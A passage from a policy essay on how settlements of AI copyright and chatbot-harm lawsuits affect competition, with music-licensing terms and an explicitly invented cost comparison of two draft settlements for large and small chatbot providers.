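The 2025 deals largely left out independent musicians, who have sued Udio and Suno separately. Complete Music Update's *Universal has settled its lawsuit with Udio* found little openness about how the record companies would share the money even with their own artists. The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner over that money in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). LexisNexis reported that the Artist Rights Alliance, a musician-led group, welcomed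 Universal's deal with Udio but said the same opportunity "must be available to all music creators".

There is still a good case for the deals. Music Business Worldwide's opinion article *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere* argues that they disprove the AI industry's claim that paying for training data is unrealistic. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that every developer can pay. The record companies influence competition mainly through their power to refuse a license. Three of them control most of the famous recordings, and a start-up that one of them turns down can't appeal to a judge or insist on a published price.

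### Terms that keep training data available

The worst problem is a settlement that gives one developer permission its competitors can't get. Drafters can avoid this by limiting the release to past conduct, as the Anthropic settlement does. The developer then gets less certainty and will probably offer less money, and it may be sued again if it copies more works. If the parties also want to license future training, owners should have to opt in. Orphan works, whose owners can't be identified or found, would then be unavailable, which is a loss, but a legislature can make them available to every developer at once.

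Licences should be non-exclusive, and the contract should rule out less obvious kinds of exclusivity. For example, a developer might ask for early access to new recordings, or for a promise that no competitor will pay less. That promise would stop a record company from offering a start-up a cheap trial licence unless it cut the large developer's price too. The tobacco settlement protects the original cigarette companies with a similar clause.

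Published rates would let a new company work out its costs before spending money on a product. The form of the rate matters as much as its level. Suppose owners charge 20 percent of revenue, with a minimum of $5 million a year. A service with revenue of $200 million pays $40 million. A newcomer with revenue of $2 million pays the $5 million minimum, which is two and a half times its revenue. Without the minimum, it would pay $400,000. Owners reasonably worry that, with no minimum, a company with no revenue would train on their music for free, so a small flat fee for developers below a certain size may be a fair compromise.

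Publishing rates could let record companies watch each other's prices and stop undercutting each other. A rate that a court or independent body can review would reduce that risk.

A collective licence for AI training could work like American music licensing. ASCAP and BMI license the public performance of millions of songs on behalf of songwriters and publishers. Under antitrust decrees that date from 1941, they must license any radio station, restaurant or other business that asks, and a federal court sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. Songwriters can still license their work directly. Under a similar scheme for AI training, a start-up would deal with one organization instead of hundreds of owners, and Thomson Reuters could not join and then refuse a competitor like ROSS.

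Such a licence must remain optional for developers as well as owners. Courts may still decide that training on lawfully bought books is fair use, and a settlement that required every developer to take a licence would then make newcomers pay for something they could legally do for free. The contract should also say that taking a licence is not an admission that training requires one, and that neither side will use the licence as evidence against a developer that has not signed. That promise would bind only the parties, so other owners could still cite the licence in court.

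## A worked comparison of two draft settlements over chatbot harms

The terms on payment, conduct and outside firms interact, and clauses that look reasonable separately can together ruin a small company. This case is invented, as are all its figures except those credited to a source.

Suppose many states have sued the leading chatbot developer over harm to its users, as at least eleven have sued OpenAI. The leader has 100 million US users, while a newcomer that nobody has sued has 1 million. The negotiators are considering two draft settlements.

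Under Draft A, every provider pays the states $1 per user a year for ten years. Every provider must also spend $20 million a year on tests and audits that the settlement prescribes. The states will pass statutes that extend both duties to outside firms.

Under Draft B, only the leader pays, and its payments of $235 million a year for three years cover only past conduct. The draft sets outcome standards, such as a maximum rate of dangerous replies in a shared set of test conversations, and does not prescribe methods. The states spend $5 million a year of their money on writing and renewing those tests. A provider that signs must spend 20 cents per user a year on testing and audits, with a minimum of $200,000. Joining is voluntary and open to any developer on these terms.

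| Yearly cost | Leader (100 million users) | Newcomer (1 million users) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft A: payment to the states | $100 million | $1 million |
| Draft A: testing and audits | $20 million | $20 million |
| **Draft A: total per user** | **$1.20** | **$21.00** |
| Draft B: payment to the states | Equivalent to $100 million | Nothing |
| Draft B: testing and audits | $20 million | $200,000, if it joins |
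| **Draft B: total per user** | **$1.20** | **$0.20** |

If the leader's investors expect a 12 percent return, the fixed sum in Draft B costs the leader as much as paying $100 million a year for ten years. The leader's costs are therefore the same under both drafts, and only the newcomer's costs differ.

The leader would still prefer Draft A. It could recover much of a $1 charge through higher prices, because its rivals would owe the charge too, but it couldn't recover a fixed sum that way. It might also gain the customers of companies that closed.

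### Whether the newcomer survives

Suppose each user brings in $4 a year after the cost of running the model, and the newcomer has other fixed costs of $2 million. The $4 is generous. Before paying for computing, Character.AI's peak revenue was about $3.20 per user a year with the 20 million users that the attorneys general counted, or $5.30 with the 12 million that iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026) reports.

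Without a settlement, the newcomer makes $2 million a year. Under Draft B it makes $1.8 million, and under Draft A it loses $19 million. To break even under Draft A it would need 7.3 million users, or 5.5 million if it could pass the whole $1 on to them. Under Draft B it needs 550,000.

If seven such newcomers closed and all their users moved to the leader, the leader would earn an extra $21 million a year after paying the $1 charge for each of those users, which is more than it spends on testing.

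A prescribed cost of $20 million a year, or about $1.7 million a month, would be a serious burden even for a well-known company. Character.AI's subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in their best month and less than $1 million in some months, according to Bot Mutiny.

### What Draft B gives up

The states would collect much less money under Draft B. If the leader has half of a market of 200 million users, Draft A raises $200 million a year. Discounted at 6 percent, ten years of that is worth $1.47 billion today. Draft B's three payments are worth $629 million, of which $37 million goes to the shared tests, so the states keep $592 million, about 40 percent of what Draft A raises.

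States that find this too little might want to add a conditional payment like the one in Meta's settlement. TikTok has since gone further. Keller (2026) reports in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that TikTok settled with Alabama in September for $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. About three-fifths of Alabama's money depends on what other states do. Keller calls Meta's version a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and has found no precedent for it. Neither kind of clause belongs in Draft B, because both pay a state to spread a deal whether or not its terms suit anyone else.

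Draft B also places no requirements on unsafe small providers unless they volunteer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the 42 attorneys general opposing Character.AI's sale allege its characters drew children into explicit sexual conversations. An official can't assume a company is safe just because it is small.

Suppose a service that meets the standards has 4 serious incidents a year per million users, and five small companion services, with a million users each, each have 60. Under Draft A, all five close and their users move to the leader, so there are 420 incidents a year. Under Draft B, if none of the five joins, there are 700, with 400 at the leader and 300 at the small services. Draft B would then protect competition but result in 280 more serious incidents a year, which is a major drawback.

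If all five joined and met the standards, the total would fall to 420. They would have some reason to join, since a good test result might win customers and would give them a better idea of what the states will accept. But the most careless providers are the least likely to join. Draft B therefore needs a short separate statute that requires every provider, whatever its size, to give children a few protections, without prescribing an expensive way to prove compliance.

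Under the Meta settlement, users who haven't completed an age check are treated as teenagers after fourteen days, according to Geist (2026). A chatbot company that couldn't afford good age checks could use a similar, cheaper method and give the teenage version to anyone who hadn't passed one. It would lose some adult customers, but it wouldn't need its own research team.

### Where to put a size threshold

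Draft B scales the cost of testing smoothly. A drafter might find it simpler to use three tiers:

| Users | Testing and audits each year |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 million | $200,000 |
| More than 2 million, up to 20 million | $2 million |
| More than 20 million | $20 million |

The leader and the newcomer would pay the same as under Draft B, so the first table would not change. But a company between them in size, with 20 million users, would owe another $18 million if it gained one more user. At $4 a user, it would need 4.5 million more users to recover that, and might reasonably decide to stop growing.

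A company might also split to reduce what it owes. A company with 24 million users owes $20 million, but two companies with 12 million each owe $4 million in total. Counting companies under common ownership together would stop this, but the company could then license its chatbot to twelve nominally independent brands with 2 million users each, which would owe $2.4 million in total. The test for combining companies should therefore also include who controls the brands and who receives most of their revenue. Using the same model shouldn't be enough, because unrelated start-ups that had downloaded the same open-weight model would then count as one large firm.

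With the smooth scale, no company gains by splitting into smaller ones. A company with 24 million users owes $4.8 million, and twelve companies with 2 million users each owe the same amount together. The disadvantage is that some audit costs don't depend on the number of users, so the $600,000 owed by a company with 3 million users might pay for only part of an audit. The states could let such companies share an auditor, or accept a narrower audit that covers only the most dangerous uses.

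The parties also have to agree on who counts as a user. Besides the counts of 12 million and 20 million users, Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI had more than 21 million US accounts. Some of those accounts were presumably dormant, but if Draft A were carelessly written, the company would owe $1 a year for each of them. It would be better to count the people who use the service each month and average those counts over a year, so that one popular week doesn't push a company over a threshold.

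A threshold copied from social media would work badly for chatbots. According to Bansal and Hendrix, Meta's test for new platforms requires five million teenage users who spend at least half an hour a day on the service. Character.AI had about 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, so it would have fallen short of the threshold unless a great many children had lied about their age. ChatGPT might fall short too, because OpenAI says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, as Levy reported. Time spent is a poor measure of risk, since a chatbot can give someone dangerous medical advice in one minute.

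### Changing the numbers

A generous exemption for small providers helps companies enter the market but can leave them unable to challenge the leader. If Draft A exempted providers with up to 10 million users from both duties, the newcomer would pay nothing, compared with 20 cents a user for joining Draft B. But suppose a company that grew past 10 million users owed $1 for each additional user, plus the full $20 million for testing. Each additional user would then be worth $3, and the company would need 6.7 million of them to get back to the profit it had made at 10 million.

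Draft B could also become as harsh as Draft A if its standards were strict enough. A company that finds no dangerous replies in n independent test conversations can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 conversations without a dangerous reply. That number is the same for a company of any size, so the testing is a fixed cost. The table assumes that running and checking each conversation costs $2.

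| Maximum rate of dangerous replies | Test conversations needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $6 million |

The newcomer's $200,000 budget easily covers the first standard. The newcomer could pay for the second out of its profit, but the third would bankrupt it. The strictest rate it could afford to test for is about 1 in 330,000, which would take all $2 million it earns. Testing for a rate of 1 in 3.5 million would cost $21 million, as much as the newcomer's total bill under Draft A.

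A leading developer has little reason to resist a strict error limit it can already meet. Geist notes that Meta's settlement specifies acceptable error more precisely than any legislation, and that its approach could become the de facto standard. A limit that suits one large defendant can therefore come to apply to companies that had no chance to question it. Strict standards may still be right for the gravest harms, but the states should then pay for central testing of the base models.

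Many of the harms in the lawsuits are also hard to express as a rate. Bernard and Hendrix describe complaints against OpenAI that range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice and weakening critical thinking. A tester can recognise when a chatbot suggests a dangerous dose of medicine, but not when it slowly weakens a user's critical thinking. Draft B should leave such harms to ordinary consumer law instead of inventing a score for them.

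The comparison of the states' revenue is less sensitive to the assumptions. Draft A would raise less than Draft B only if the number of users it could charge for fell from 200 million to about 80 million. A drop that large could happen if most people use chatbots for free and developers respond to the charge by ending free access. If the states can't collect from outside firms, their doubts about the leader's future matter more. A 5 percent chance each year that the leader fails and stops paying is then enough to make its three large payments worth about as much as ten smaller ones.

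Draft A's safety advantage over Draft B depends on where people go when the small services close. If some of the 5 million users move to services without safeguards, or to models they run at home without safeguards, and the rate of serious incidents there is 200 per million, Draft A prevents more harm as long as fewer than about 1.4 million people make that move. Nobody has a good estimate of how many companion chatbot users would do so, since they may be unusually attached to a particular character or eager to avoid restrictions.

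### Open-weight models

Every pack of cigarettes has a manufacturer and a seller, and a state can charge either. A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a laptop has no seller, and the developer that published the model doesn't know who is using it, so Draft A's charge can't reach that person. Charging the developer for each download wouldn't work either, because one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

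If Draft A's statute counted the publisher as a provider anyway, the publisher would owe $20 million a year for testing models it gives away. It would probably stop publishing them in the United States, and newcomers that had adapted them to save money would have to train their own or buy from a large competitor.

Under Draft B, the duty falls on whoever offers a chatbot to the public. The publisher of an open-weight model could have the model put through the shared tests, and companies building on it could reuse the results. If testing the base model costs $100,000 and 50 companies rely on it, the cost works out to $2,000 per company. Each company would still have to test its finished product, because further training can remove a model's safeguards.

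Neither draft addresses someone running an open-weight model on a laptop, a gap that may grow as home computers improve. Kahn reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned of a coming "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open-source models. He may be right about the danger, but a settlement over chatbot harms is a bad place to restrict open-weight models, because the defendant competes with them and their publishers have no part in the negotiations. Legislators who want such restrictions should debate them in public.

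### Foreign developers

Draft A could favor the companies that the states can control least. A foreign company with no American office could ignore the draft's statute and pay nothing, while an American newcomer of the same size would pay $21 million.

States had the same trouble with foreign cigarette makers and responded with lists of approved brands. For chatbots, the obvious place to enforce such a list is an app store. That would give the stores' owners a great deal of power, and one of them, Google, has its own chatbot. The list would also be easy to avoid, since people can use most chatbots through a website.

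Draft B creates less of a problem because it adds little to anyone's costs. A foreign developer saves only 20 cents a user by staying out. If it wants to join, it should need only an agent in the United States who can accept legal papers, and enough money or insurance to pay a judgment. If it stays out and harms people, the states can sue it, and a judge who finds serious harm can order app stores to remove it, but collecting damages from it might still be impossible. This difficulty doesn't arise when an American company runs a foreign open-weight model for its customers, because the American company is the provider.

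### Products built on another company's model

Suppose a tutoring service with a million students buys answers from the leader's model. Under Draft A, the service owes $1 per student. If the leader must also count those students as its users, it will add another $1 per student to the service's bill. The leader's own tutoring product would owe only $1 per student. Simply writing "every provider" would therefore have given the leader a reason to compete with its customers and a cost advantage over them.

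Liability rules can have a similar effect. Kahn warns that strict liability might push AI developers to move into their customers' markets. A developer that is liable for everything a tutoring service does with its model may prefer to run the service itself so that it can control what students see.

Draft B lets the tutoring service rely on its supplier's test results for the underlying model. The supplier must disclose known weaknesses and give notice, perhaps 60 days, before changing the model, except for urgent security repairs. Without that notice, a small service could suddenly fail tests it had just passed because the supplier had updated the model.

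The drafter should also leave out the equal-treatment clause in Meta's settlement, which resembles the one that protects the original cigarette companies. Bansal and Hendrix report that if a state settles comparable claims with another company on more favorable terms, Meta gets the same treatment. Another clause is worth copying. If Meta accepts stricter terms in one state, all the settling states get them within 30 days. Copying it would help keep the leader's duties uniform across states without affecting its competitors.

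### Ten-year rules for products that change in months

If Draft A required the states to approve each major model, and approval took two months, a developer that releases three a year would need 30 approvals over the ten-year settlement and would spend half of each year waiting for them. The leader could wait comfortably, since its existing product would still have 100 million users. A newcomer whose only advantage was a better model might run out of money.

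The states have grounds for wanting tests before release. Their complaints accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing. Draft B addresses this concern by requiring a provider to run the shared tests and publish the results before it releases a model, though the provider wouldn't need permission to release it. A state that saw an alarming result could ask a judge for an emergency order. This is riskier than requiring advance approval. The risk is acceptable for most updates to a tutoring app, but it may be too great for a model with unusually dangerous abilities.

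Some rules will stop making sense. For example, a two-hour daily limit suits a feed that people scroll through but means little for an AI agent that works on a task all night while its user sleeps. Draft B's technical duties should therefore lapse after three years unless the states can justify renewing them.

The length of a duty shouldn't depend on what competitors do, as it does for Meta. According to Platformer, Meta's two-hour limit and its night-time block on notifications will last five years, or ten if YouTube and TikTok adopt the same restrictions. If the limits protect teenagers, they will be just as useful in the sixth year whether or not the other companies adopt them.

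### What to monitor after signing

Market share alone is a poor measure of entrenchment, because the big cigarette companies lost share after 1998 while their profits recovered. The states need several measures, a baseline for each, and thresholds that both sides accept before signing. The thresholds here are suggestions that a drafter should adjust to the market.

| Sign | What to measure | When to start a review |
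|---|---|---|
| Entry | New chatbots that reach 100,000 US users | Over two years, half the earlier number or fewer |
| Exits | Small providers that close | Any two in a year that would have broken even without the settlement's duties |
| Market share | Combined share of providers with under 10 million users | Falls by a quarter within two years |
| Prices | Subscription prices, limits on free use, and the leader's profit per user | Prices rise by more than 125 percent of the added cost per user |
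| Compliance cost | Cost per user, by size of firm | Small firms pay more than five times as much as the leader |
| Harm | Serious incidents at outside firms | Their share of incidents is more than twice their share of users |

The states can apply the compliance-cost test before anyone signs. Draft A fails it because the newcomer would pay 17.5 times as much per user as the leader.

The 125 percent threshold for prices comes from the Federal Trade Commission staff's tobacco estimates. Chatbot prices may be falling for other reasons, so they should be compared with the prices of similar products that the settlement doesn't cover. A company can also raise its effective price by cutting what free users get.

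Entry will vary by chance. If eight new chatbots normally pass 100,000 users each year, independently of each other, there is about a 10 percent chance that four or fewer will do so in a given year even if nothing has changed. Over two years, the chance of eight or fewer is only about 2 percent. The drawback of the two-year test is that it would miss a real halving of entry about four times in ten, which is one reason not to rely on entry alone.

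Exits are the easiest sign to misread. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August 2026. Draft A's testing and its charge on 21 million accounts would have cost the company about $3.4 million a month. It would have been losing money even without Draft A, which fits Koebler's reading of its finances, so its failure would not have counted towards the threshold. This test can miss companies that closed because investors feared the settlement, so the reviewer should also ask investors why they stopped funding small developers.

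A sale isn't necessarily an exit either. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's announcement of its bankruptcy, warned that the company would shut the platform down if it received no suitable bid. By December the company had a buyer and a backup bidder, and it expected to complete the sale around the end of the month, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. If the court approves the sale, a reviewer should record a change of owner and then check whether the new owner keeps the platform running. A purchase by the market leader would be different because it would remove a competitor.

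The threshold for harm, by contrast, could lead to stricter rules. In the invented case, the five small services have under 5 percent of users but would account for 43 percent of serious incidents if they stayed out of Draft B. The states should then examine those five companies and extend specific protections to them, instead of holding every small developer to all of the leader's obligations.

Crossing a threshold should start a review with a deadline of perhaps 90 days, after which the judge decides whether to suspend or revise the term responsible. If crossing it changed a duty automatically, companies would have a reason to manipulate the figures. The states should publish an AI settlement as searchable text and its monitoring data as a spreadsheet, with small firms' confidential figures combined into groups, so that outsiders can check the work. The official copy of TikTok's settlement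 with Alabama couldn't be searched, and Keller had to make a usable version and her own table comparing it with Meta's.
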